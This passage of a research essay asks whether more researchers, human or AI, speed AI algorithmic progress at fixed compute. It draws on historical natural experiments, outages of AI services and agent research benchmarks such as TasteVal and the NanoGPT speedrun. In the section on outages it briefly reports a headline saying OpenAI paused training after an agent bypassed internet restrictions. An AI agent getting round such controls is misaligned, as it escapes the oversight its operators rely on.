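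Dates alone do not prove that two teams worked independently, although 17 days is too short for one to have copied the other. The methods in a pair are also not perfect substitutes. FlashAttention, for example, also made attention faster. But the list includes only methods used in two families of models, so it misses rivals that neither family adopted.

Take the pair on attention memory, and suppose that each team had an independent 50 per cent chance of being among the missing. In half of all cases the first team is still there, and nothing changes. In a quarter, only the second team is there, and the discovery comes 5.5 months late. In the remaining quarter both are missing, and the discovery waits for a third team, which would have arrived D months after the original date. The average delay is

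5.5/4 + D/4 ≈ 1.4 + D/4 months.

The average delay is 4.4 months if D is one year and 10.4 months if D is three years. Only 1.4 months of either average comes from the dates. The other 3 or 9 months depend on what a team that nobody observed would have done, because other people stop trying to invent a method once it is public.

The transformer matters far more than anything else on Barnett's list. If there were a 50 per cent chance that its inventors were missing, the average delay would be half the time a replacement took. The transformer accounts for a large share of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, so the estimate for the whole field depends heavily on a guess about how long it would have taken to replace one paper.

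A late discovery does not always delay the ones that build on it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* says that multi-query attention made long texts practical in 2019 but reduced quality somewhat, and that later versions restored most of the lost quality. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* names grouped-query attention as the next step, which Barnett dates to May 2023. Because more than three years separated the two, multi-query attention could have come a year later without delaying grouped-query attention.

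Researchers would also have adapted to having more chips per person. Higher salaries might have attracted physicists and software engineers, undoing part of the cut. Managers would have dropped their least promising projects first, so the field would have lost less than half of its useful work. DeepSeek's work under restrictions on advanced chips is a partial parallel. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for a Llama model of similar or lower performance. How well a field would adapt to a shortage of people is much less clear.

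### What a formula adds

Estimating the total delay requires a formula, because adding up delays discovery by discovery soon becomes impossible. Suppose algorithmic efficiency actually tripled each year from 2017 to 2024, and the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. Greenblatt and Lifland used a power of 0.7 for moderate changes in workforce. Davidson prefers about 0.4 and mentions evidence for values as low as 0.2, but says there is little evidence overall. The table shows how far behind the smaller field would be after eight years. The last column also accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, using β = 0.5 in Jones's formula.

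| Power on the number of researchers | Slowdown at any moment | Lag if ideas stay equally hard to find | Lag if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 12 months | 3 months |
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 23 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 37 months | 10 months |

The lags in the last column are much shorter because the smaller field has easier ideas left to find. After the first few years, it stays a roughly constant number of months behind, even though it has half as many researchers throughout.

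The result can't test asymmetry, because a power law is always symmetric. The equal-weight CES curves could be used instead. If their slowdowns from half the labour lasted for all eight years and ideas got harder to find as before, the lag would be about 9 months with σ at 0.5 and 7 months with σ at 2. A historian would have to know the delay to within a month or so to tell poor substitution from easy substitution, and the uncertainty about the delay from a single missing team is larger than that.

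A larger cut would separate the curves better but make the history harder to reconstruct. With a hundredth of the researchers, nearly every known discovery might disappear, and King and Zeng's warning about distant counterfactuals would fully apply.

### More researchers instead of fewer

Imagining a history with more AI researchers is even harder than imagining one with fewer. One has to add discoveries that nobody made, or move real ones to an earlier date, rather than just remove discoveries that people made.

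Some discoveries look as though they could have come earlier. Rabe and Staats's experiments on attention memory used about a twentieth as many operations as the original transformer paper, yet appeared four and a half years after it. Rotary position embedding, which encodes each word's position in a text, needed only about 2.4 times as much compute as the transformer paper and came more than three and a half years later. Researchers in 2018 had enough chips for either. With more researchers, the field might have found both sooner, which suggests that compute was not the only limit on progress in those years.

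Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. In 2018 few people were training models on long texts, so saving memory mattered less, and nobody knew which of many small experiments would succeed. Levy notes that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. A fairer test would take the ideas researchers had written down by 2018 and count how many of the good ones still needed someone to try them.

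The discoveries that used little compute are also mostly old. Seven of the 14 innovations that Barnett dates to 2023 or later used more than 8 × 10^22 operations, over two thousand times as many as the transformer paper. Extra researchers in 2018 could have tried a neglected idea on a few chips. Whether extra researchers could do this today depends on how much of that compute the newer discoveries needed, and the published papers report only how much was used.

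## What happened when research fields suddenly lost or gained people?

Sometimes a field loses or gains many researchers at once. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and Soviet mathematicians moved abroad after the Soviet Union collapsed. Economists have measured what happened to research after events like these. Their studies are not about AI, but they involve much less guesswork than a counterfactual history because they follow actual departures and arrivals.

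### What makes an event usable

A natural experiment on labour must not change equipment, funding or demand for the results, and its cause must be unrelated to how well the research was going. To measure its effect, economists also need records of how much labour changed and a similar group that the event didn't affect.

The unaffected group shows what would have happened without the event. Suppose a university department loses some of its staff, and its output falls from 100 papers a year to 70. Over the same years, similar departments that lost nobody fall from 100 papers to 90 because of a general cut in funding. The loss of staff therefore reduced the department's output by about 22 per cent, from 90 papers to 70, rather than by 30 per cent. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the event.

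Many large events leave no unaffected group for comparison. For example, *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) examines how scientific teams divided their tasks before and after general-purpose language models became widely available in late 2022. ChatGPT's release affected every team in the sample, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the release from the effects of other changes at the time.

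### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) is the study closest to the question of labour and compute. It compares a loss of people with a loss of facilities in the same university system. Ordinary records would not allow this comparison, because a successful department attracts good scientists and also gets money for buildings, so it would be hard to tell which of the two caused its success, or whether its success caused both.

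Two events changed the staff and facilities of university departments for reasons outside the departments' control. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, from German and Austrian universities, which affected some departments much more than others. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed facilities at some universities but not at others. Waldinger measured how departments' scientific output changed after each shock.

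| | 10 per cent shock to scientists | 10 per cent shock to facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run fall in output | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |
| Long run | The fall persisted | Output recovered |

These figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much output typically varies between departments, rather than in percentages. If one standard deviation were half of the average department's output, losing 10 per cent of its scientists would reduce an average department's output by 10 per cent. If it were as large as the average, the reduction would be 20 per cent. Whatever the conversion, losing scientists reduced output four times as much in the short run as losing the same share of facilities.

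If doubling both inputs would have doubled output, this ratio implies an elasticity of about 0.8 for scientists and 0.2 for facilities. In the CES formula with σ at 0.5, a labour weight of 0.8 means that ten times the labour makes progress 3.6 times faster, and a tenth of the labour makes it 8.2 times slower. With the labour weight of one-third that Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest for AI, the factors are 1.4 and 4.0. Extra labour would therefore speed up AI research much more if that research depended as little on its equipment as these departments did on their buildings.

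AI research probably depends more on equipment than the fields Waldinger studied. A theorist can work in a borrowed room, but an AI researcher can't test a training method without chips. The bombing figures are also a poor guide to the effects of a lasting shortage of equipment, because universities could rebuild. In an early draft, Waldinger describes both the loss of scientists and the bombing damage as extensive but temporary.

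The dismissals had lasting effects partly because star scientists were among those who left. Waldinger found that losing them reduced output much more than losing others, because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists. A department that lost a star in the 1930s also lost people who might have joined later. Its long-run decline therefore reflects a larger loss of labour than the original dismissals, so dividing that decline by the original loss would overstate the elasticity.

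Dismissed scientists who found posts abroad could continue their work, so some of the research their departments lost took place elsewhere. Waldinger's results measure the loss to a department, which may be much larger than the loss to the field. The same applies when an AI company loses researchers to a competitor.

### When laboratories burn down

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) found in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* that whether scientists can easily replace what they work with depends on the equipment, so the recovery after the bombing may not be typical. They studied about a hundred fires, floods, crimes and other mishaps at research institutions in Europe and North America, leaving out any that caused casualties. They matched each head of an affected laboratory with a similar scientist at another institution, for a total of 488 people.

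The affected scientists published 16 per cent less on average and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. Their impact-weighted output fell by 18 per cent. To check that the lost equipment was responsible, Baruffaldi and Gaessler also looked at 348 heads of undamaged laboratories in the same departments. The output of this group hardly changed, and neither did that of scientists who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment and material.

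The lasting harm came from losing things that scientists had made themselves. For example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Losing equipment that a laboratory could buy again reduced output for two years at most. Baruffaldi and Gaessler consider this consistent with Waldinger's result, and add that a department, unlike an individual, can also recover by replacing its scientists.

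AI companies can buy chips, so the closer match to the genetic strains is a company's internal code, training data and records of past experiments. Researchers build these up over years, so they are partly stored labour. A company that suddenly loses half its researchers can still use them for a while, so the immediate slowdown may understate the effect of a lasting shortage. A commenter noticed the opposite bias in SlowCorp, whose methods did not suit its small workforce. It isn't clear which bias would be larger.

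Among scientists who lost specialised equipment or material, those in older laboratories moved furthest into new topics, and their output returned to normal. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that the old equipment had kept these scientists on topics that no longer offered much, but cannot rule out other explanations, such as the seniority of people with older laboratories.

### Deaths of leading scientists

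An unexpected death removes a researcher for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 academic stars who died early and suddenly. The stars' collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and stayed lower.

If a star had 50 equally productive collaborators, a fall of 5 to 8 per cent in their output would equal the whole output of 2.5 to 4 of them. The star's own work would be lost too, so counting only the missing person would greatly understate the total loss.

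Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin that looked at the whole field. After a star died, collaborators published far fewer papers in the star's field, compared with similar fields, but other scientists published 8 per cent more. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before. The study attributes this to outsiders being reluctant to challenge a star who is still alive.

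Whether a field loses or gains overall depends on how much of its work the collaborators do. If they write a fifth of its papers and then publish 40 per cent less, the field would lose 8 per cent of its output. An 8 per cent increase from everyone else would make up 6.4 percentage points of that, leaving a net loss of 1.6 per cent. A study of the collaborators alone would therefore greatly overstate the field's loss.

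These deaths show that individuals can matter a great deal to those around them, but they provide little evidence about how progress depends on the total amount of labour. Each death removes one person from a large field, and newcomers may soon more than replace that person's hours of work.

### Arrivals from abroad

Many of the chemists who fled Nazi Germany moved to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compared patents by US inventors in these chemists' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. It was still higher in the 1950s, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

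The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to grow in America, so Moser and colleagues also used the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they moved to the United States. They could do this because the Nazi government did not base its dismissals on the prospects of American chemistry. This analysis also showed a substantial increase.

Moser and colleagues found that the 31 per cent increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, while inventors who were already there did not become more productive. Total labour therefore grew by more than the number of émigrés, so the 31 per cent is not the return to a few extra chemists alone. Calculating an elasticity requires knowing the full increase in researchers and any extra equipment they used.

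More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse of the Soviet Union, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the main study. That study, Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet research to those whose work did not. The mathematicians whose work overlapped became less productive and wrote fewer papers of outstanding influence. More of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing.

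Borjas and Doran found that the arrivals' papers made up for the lost American ones, but found no evidence that the total grew much. The limited number of university posts is a more likely reason for this than extreme diminishing returns to mathematicians. If the newcomers took jobs that Americans would otherwise have held, the number of working mathematicians hardly changed, and the study measures competition for jobs more than the value of additional labour.

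The cleanest evidence on arrivals comes from a lottery for H-1B visas, which let US companies employ skilled foreigners. When companies apply for more visas than the government can grant, it chooses some of the winners at random. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared companies that won with companies that lost, and found that winning had at most a modest effect on innovation. It also found that companies that hire H-1B workers usually innovate more because they differ from other companies in other ways. Random selection prevents those differences from being mistaken for an effect of the visas.

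But each additional visa displaced about 1.5 other workers, so a company that won one more visa ended up, on average, with about half a worker fewer than a similar company that lost. The lottery chose the winners fairly, but it did not increase labour, so its small effect on innovation cannot show that extra labour is useless. By contrast, another analysis, of the 2007 lottery, found that winning companies grew and did not displace native-born graduates overall.

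### Do losses hurt more than gains help?

The table sets the studies of people side by side.

| Event | Measured result | What probably happened to labour |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals in Nazi Germany | Lasting fall in departments' output | Fell, and fell further as stars stopped attracting others |
| Deaths of stars | Collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent | Fell by one person, then newcomers arrived |
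| Émigré chemists | US patenting in their fields rose by 31 per cent | Rose by more than the number of émigrés |
| Soviet mathematicians | No evidence of a large rise in total output | Arrivals took the place of Americans |
| H-1B lotteries | At most a modest effect on innovation | Fell slightly at winning companies |

Losing researchers did clear and lasting damage, while two of the three studies of arrivals found little benefit. This may not mean that losing researchers matters more than gaining them, because in both of those studies total labour probably did not rise much, if at all. In American chemistry, where labour clearly did rise, the benefit was large.

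The people who left also differ from those who arrived. The deaths removed stars, and the dismissals did the most damage where stars left, while a visa lottery brings in people with a wide range of ability. That difference might explain why the losses were large and the gains small. The studies also use different measures, and there is no obvious way to compare a fall in a chemistry department's papers with a rise in patents.

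Even with a perfect pair of studies, it would be hard to tell whether losing researchers slows progress more than gaining them speeds it up if the changes were as small as 10 per cent. On the flattening curve 2L/(1 + L) from the first section, cutting labour by a tenth (a factor of 1.11) slows progress by a factor of 1.056, and increasing labour by a factor of 1.11 speeds progress up by a factor of 1.053. No historical study could detect that difference. Useful evidence would have to come from a field that both lost and gained many people of similar ability, and where the newcomers added to the workforce instead of replacing it.

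### Researchers who change companies

AI companies often hire from each other, so the same event can produce both a loss and a gain. If 20 researchers move from one company to another, the researchers lost and gained are equally good because they are the same people. This avoids one of the main problems with comparing dismissed German scientists to visa lottery winners, which is that the two groups may differ in quality.

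Most moves of researchers between AI companies are too small to show much about how labour affects progress, and the large ones coincide with other changes. Microsoft hired most of the start-up Inflection's staff in 2024, but Inflection then changed its line of business. When Meta recruited many researchers from other leading companies in 2025, it was also spending far more on chips. People may also leave because a project is going badly, which would make their departure look more damaging than it was. They also take ideas with them, so their new employer gains knowledge as well as labour.

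No published study appears to measure how such moves affected algorithmic progress. Such a study would need dated lists of research staff and of the chips available to each team, covering perhaps a year before and after each move. It would also need a measure of each team's algorithmic progress, which companies do not publish.

Visa rules offer similar opportunities, especially if a lottery decides who can come. But if someone is refused a visa, a leading company may employ them in a foreign office. A study would have to record where people worked and whom the company hired instead, to avoid counting a transfer from California to London as a loss of labour.

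Researchers could also compare real companies with unusual numbers of chips per researcher, as the SlowCorp thought experiment does with imaginary ones. However, companies choose their own ratios, so the comparison fails the condition that the cause of the differences be unrelated to research. A new company with many chips and few staff may also progress quickly by copying published methods, which would make labour look less important than it is. Sudden changes in a company's ratio would be better evidence than permanent differences between companies.

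### Export controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls change compute rather than labour, so they could provide only indirect evidence about the effect of extra labour, as randomly cutting teams' compute budgets would.

For example, if halving a company's experiment compute slowed progress by a factor of 1.5, doubling its labour instead would speed progress up by a factor of 2/1.5, or 1.33. The more that losing chips slowed progress, the less extra labour could have sped it up without more chips.

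Nobody seems to have used the controls in this way, and it would be difficult. Chinese companies could stockpile chips before new rules took effect, buy less powerful versions or rent computing power abroad. This makes the size of the cut in compute uncertain, and an error there would also cause an error in the estimate for labour. The controls also applied to the whole country, so the obvious comparison group is American companies, which differ in many other ways. Chinese companies can also learn from American research, which would hide part of the effect of the cut.

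A better comparison might be between Chinese companies that had stockpiled many chips before a rule changed and similar companies that had not. This would require records of which chips each company could actually use, how it divided them between experiments and other work, and how quickly its algorithms improved.

### When AI labour stops

As AI systems do more research work, an outage at one provider becomes a sudden loss of labour for its customers. Other providers' customers can keep working, so they serve as the comparison group that was missing when ChatGPT was released.

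Outages of AI services have become common enough to study. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports Ookla's analysis of user complaints about four AI services in the United States. Ookla counted a day as a serious disruption if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. There were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Anthropic's Claude. Part of the increase may come from user growth, since more users file more complaints and Ookla used one median for the whole period.

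Complaints about an outage do not show how much work people lost. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports that, during a Claude outage in February 2026, a start-up founder joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90 per cent.

Existing research on interruptions concerns other kinds of work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of call-centre workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first got it, perhaps because they had learnt from it. If researchers also learn from AI tools, the slowdown during an outage would understate how much the tools have contributed.

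*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied a small group of knowledge workers who kept diaries during four days without language models and then gave interviews. A study like this can show how people reorganise their work, but not how much a research team's output would fall.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which lasted about four weeks, provided a larger test. *Beyond Code* (2025), which also uses the ban, describes an earlier analysis of Italian software developers. That analysis found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output, although they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. This is weak evidence about AI research in 2026 because the analysis covered a short period and AI systems had limited abilities in 2023.

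A ban that ends can't test whether returns to labour are asymmetric, even though it includes both a loss and a gain. Losing labour and then regaining it covers the same stretch of the curve relating labour to progress, so the slowdown and the recovery should be equal whatever labour beyond the original level would achieve. Any difference between them would show that people had adapted or learnt something, not that returns were asymmetric.

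One advantage of outages over planned trials is that they affect even people who would never have volunteered. When METR (2026) tried to measure how AI tools affect software developers, more of them refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made the speed-up from AI look smaller than it was.

No study appears to have examined how AI outages affect AI research. Public data would not be enough for one, because an AI company's staff may use internal systems that keep working when the public service fails. The company would need logs of internal outages, each team's AI use before them, and the experiments each team started and finished before and after. Since most outages last hours and research results take weeks, such a study could measure delays to tasks much more easily than lost algorithmic progress. Teams that switch to another provider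 during an outage would also lose less labour than the company would estimate from its logs.

The pauses of 2026 lasted longer. Axios reported (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026) that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. This mainly stopped a use of compute, so researchers could still plan and analyse experiments. It may also have freed chips for other work.

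OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, saying it would stop other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as "inference with tool-use" (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). AI agents need tools to write code and start experiments, so the pause reduced AI labour, but it also stopped many of the experiments that this labour would have supported.

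A slowdown during this pause would therefore be hard to interpret. Labour and experiments fell together, so the slowdown would not show how easily one can replace the other. OpenAI also had a new reason to move people to safety work, and its other models may have taken over some tasks. The end of the pause could be more informative. If OpenAI let agents use tools again some weeks before it resumed training, or let some teams restart before others, its records could show the effect of restoring AI labour while experiments stayed limited.

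## What do controlled experiments at fixed compute show?

A planned experiment can vary research labour while holding compute fixed, which OpenAI's pause did not do. AI agents have made such experiments much cheaper, since they can carry out a small research project for a few hundred dollars.

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024), an early example, compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning tasks under several time budgets. METR (2026) notes that the agents did better than people on short time budgets and worse on long ones. But participants had to write code as well as choose what to try, so a high score could come from good programming instead of good research decisions.

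### Separating decisions from coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits each project between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, the person or AI model under test, describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next. The Coder is always an AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It writes and runs the code, and is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Two AI monitors check the messages between them. One rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder, and the other rejects Coder reports that contain research advice.

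Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and can last up to 120 hours in total. Time spent thinking does not count towards the 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but they published a similar task that they did not use. In that task, the Researcher picks about a tenth of a large collection of raw web pages in nine languages, and the Coder trains a small language model on the selection. The score depends on how well the model predicts other, high-quality text.

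The 24 human experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then made one attempt without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts tried each task, and their best attempt became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested 20 AI models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task.

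Their main measure is the compute multiplier. Suppose the best expert finishes a task with a score of 70 after 40 hours of computing. A model that reaches 70 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model ends with a score of 50 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 50 after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The comparison always uses the lower of the two final scores, because both runs reached it.

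A model that overtakes the expert early would get no credit for what it achieves afterwards, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0, a slightly older model, and then convert the result. If a new model were twice as efficient as an older one, and the older one were 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the new model would get a multiplier of 2.4.

Measuring how long each run takes to reach the same score is the milestone method recommended earlier for experiments on labour. A multiplier of 2 means that research makes twice as much progress per hour of chip time.

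### Twice as fast, but only slightly further

The table gives some of the results. The last column is the final score after 40 hours, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
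| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | – | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5, the best model, needed less than half the compute that the experts needed to reach the same score. Its runs cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the figure for any one model.

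The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear sign of acceleration.

The two measures can differ this much because extra compute improves a score less and less as a run goes on. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.12 to the final score. A model 2.3 times as efficient as the experts is about 1.2 doublings ahead of them, so it finishes about 0.14 above them, at about 1.14, as Opus 5.5 did. Doubling its efficiency would add only another 0.12.

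With the same chips, the better researcher made progress more than twice as fast, though their lead in final score after 40 hours was modest. Returns to labour concern the pace of research, so final scores alone could understate the benefit of better researchers.

The three-month doubling time describes how fast AI labour is improving, and it may not continue. Jaffe and Sherburn assumed that it would and put the trend into the AI Futures Model. The share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on their small tasks.

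### Were the experts near the limit?

These results are the most direct test so far of the saturation claim, that researchers already use their compute nearly as well as possible. If the multiplier is 2.3, the experts' choices achieved at most 43 per cent (1/2.3) of what the best possible choices would have, well below the 90 per cent in the earlier example. If it is 1.15, the bottom of the interval, they could have achieved up to 87 per cent, so a mild version of the claim could still be true.

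The test is demanding because it compares a model's average run with the best human attempt at each task. Opus 5.5 would do even better compared with a typical expert. We can't calculate how much better, because Jaffe and Sherburn say the variation between people is large and plot a band for it, but give no figures for individual experts.

Even with those figures, it would be hard to say how much the experts differ in taste, because each made only one attempt and some were probably luckier than others. Luck can matter a lot in this kind of work. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with the same cap on computing in every run. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Runs of the same combination typically differed by more than the averages of the best and worst combinations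 did. When they compared three runs of each combination, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

The models do not seem to be near the limit either. In the strongest human runs in TasteVal, researchers first measured how much a result varies when nothing changes, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. They compared the models' error with the error from guessing that each score would match the previous one, and with the minimum error that random variation leaves. The best models had closed only about half the gap between the two. Closing all of it would require knowing the answers in advance, but a researcher who closed more of it could skip more of the experiments that fail.

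The saturation claim could still hold at leading companies. The experts were new to their tasks and worked alone for a few days, whereas a leading company's staff may have spent years on the same training method, which could have brought them much closer to the limit than a few days of work would.

The models' submissions give this reply some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 final submissions by how original they were, and it found none with a truly new component. Most of the efficient runs combined published methods, but so did 72 per cent of the experts' submissions. This suggests that the models mainly chose and applied known methods better than the experts did, which would help less on a problem where a company had already tried the published methods.

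Conditions in TasteVal are also easier than in frontier research. The Researcher gets a clear score, usually within ten minutes of finishing an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. The drop could have been due to chance, and no expert tried the harder versions. The Researcher does not choose the problem, and every experiment fits on one chip. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence on whether better researchers could manage with fewer near-frontier experiments, which is the main question in the dispute about compute.

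### A problem that people have already worked on

The NanoGPT speedrun, the public training competition described earlier, is closer to the situation of a company's experienced staff. People had been improving the program for almost two years when METR gave it to six AI models. The starting version took about 86 seconds to train. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including on the 32 H100 chips for its experiments.

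METR compared the agents with people using the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people for the same money at smaller budgets, but less at larger ones. To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI system estimate the hours behind every record. Both methods implied very roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent cut in training time.

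GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent faster, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed $1,000 for a 1 per cent gain, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400.

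Jaffe and Sherburn cite this study as a sign that agents are approaching experts' cost-effectiveness. METR itself concludes, more modestly, that agents working alone have had very little effect on progress in the competition.

The comparison did not hold compute fixed, but the agents had more of it. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. The two contributors METR interviewed had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips and had set 25 records between them. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents' extra compute did not make up for their weaker ideas. According to the competition's maintainer, most of the agents' changes amounted to adjusting settings.

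Opus 4.8 performed very differently in the two studies. In TasteVal it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, but in the speedrun it found little more after a gain that would take people a few days. The studies also had different budgets and tools, but the most likely reason for the difference is that the speedrun's easy gains were already gone. METR interprets the agents' curves this way, as an example of Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model.

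Human progress in the speedrun did not flatten in this way. The estimated cost of a 1 per cent gain stayed about the same while people cut training time from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR finds this surprising and doubts that it would last over a wider range. Still, people kept finding improvements to the same program, so the agents' ceiling was due to their own limits.

On some kinds of problem, newer models may not have a ceiling below human level. On four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at every observed cost, so its expenditure horizon there is undefined. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for Opus 5.5 on the speedrun.

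### Longer runs and larger budgets

Researchers can also vary labour by letting the same agent work for longer. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025, removed each paper's proposed method, and asked agents to find their own. Each agent had a single GPU for up to 24 hours. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods supplied with the task in only 1 of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the method removed from the paper. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours on average.

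The original papers had already achieved more on these research problems, so the problems themselves did not cause the plateau. Garikaparthi and colleagues blame faults in the agent, such as impatience, overconfidence in weak ideas and limited memory for long projects. Better agents keep improving their solutions for longer. In TasteVal, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's.

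A longer run also gives an agent more compute, since the chip keeps running. The flattening within a run therefore shows how gains become harder to find as both labour and compute accumulate. It doesn't show what a faster or better agent would achieve with the same chip.

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, changed the compute budget and kept the agent the same. Agents had $500 to train, run and test an open language model, aiming to raise its benchmark scores. This budget excluded the cost of the agents' own reasoning. Meng and colleagues then repeated four of these projects with $1,000. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 3 percentage points, and the fourth fell by 6 points even though the agent spent almost twice as much.

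This is one half of the two-by-two design described earlier, but it is weak evidence about the value of compute. Each combination was run once, and no run used up its budget. The agents stopped because they decided they were finished, so compute did not limit them. One model, GPT-6 Sol, spent only 6.5 per cent of its budget across five projects.

An agent can also spend less effort on experiments and more on deciding which to run. In *PRIMESCIENTIST*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes several research plans, keeps the untested ones, and goes back to them as results come in. They compared it with Karpathy's simpler program, which keeps changing its current best version. Both used GPT-5 and had the same allowance of 1.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

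On 12 tasks that involved rediscovering known results in AI research, the planning system scored 0.77 on average and the simpler one 0.70. The planning system also made fewer attempts, about 13 compared with 27. Most of the difference in scores came from one task. Without it, the averages were 0.75 and 0.73. In a separate test with three repetitions on six programming tasks, scores were almost identical and the planning system made 24 per cent fewer attempts.

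More planning therefore seems to replace some experiments, which must be possible if labour can make up for scarce compute. But Yu and colleagues fixed the number of tokens without matching chip time. Fewer attempts would save compute only if each attempt used about as much compute as before.

In another comparison, they changed only the rule for choosing which plan to pursue. On eight tasks, choosing at random scored 0.55, and their own rule scored 0.60. This difference is much smaller than the ninefold one in the earlier saturation example. However, the random rule picked from plans that GPT-5 had already selected as worth proposing, and rules can reach similar final scores at very different speeds, as happened in TasteVal.

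### The results against the predicted curves

The experiments are most informative about the quality of labour. TasteVal found that gains increased as models approached and passed the level of present researchers, whereas the saturated curve in the earlier table of predictions flattens at that level. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points, and this faster trend continued beyond the experts' level.

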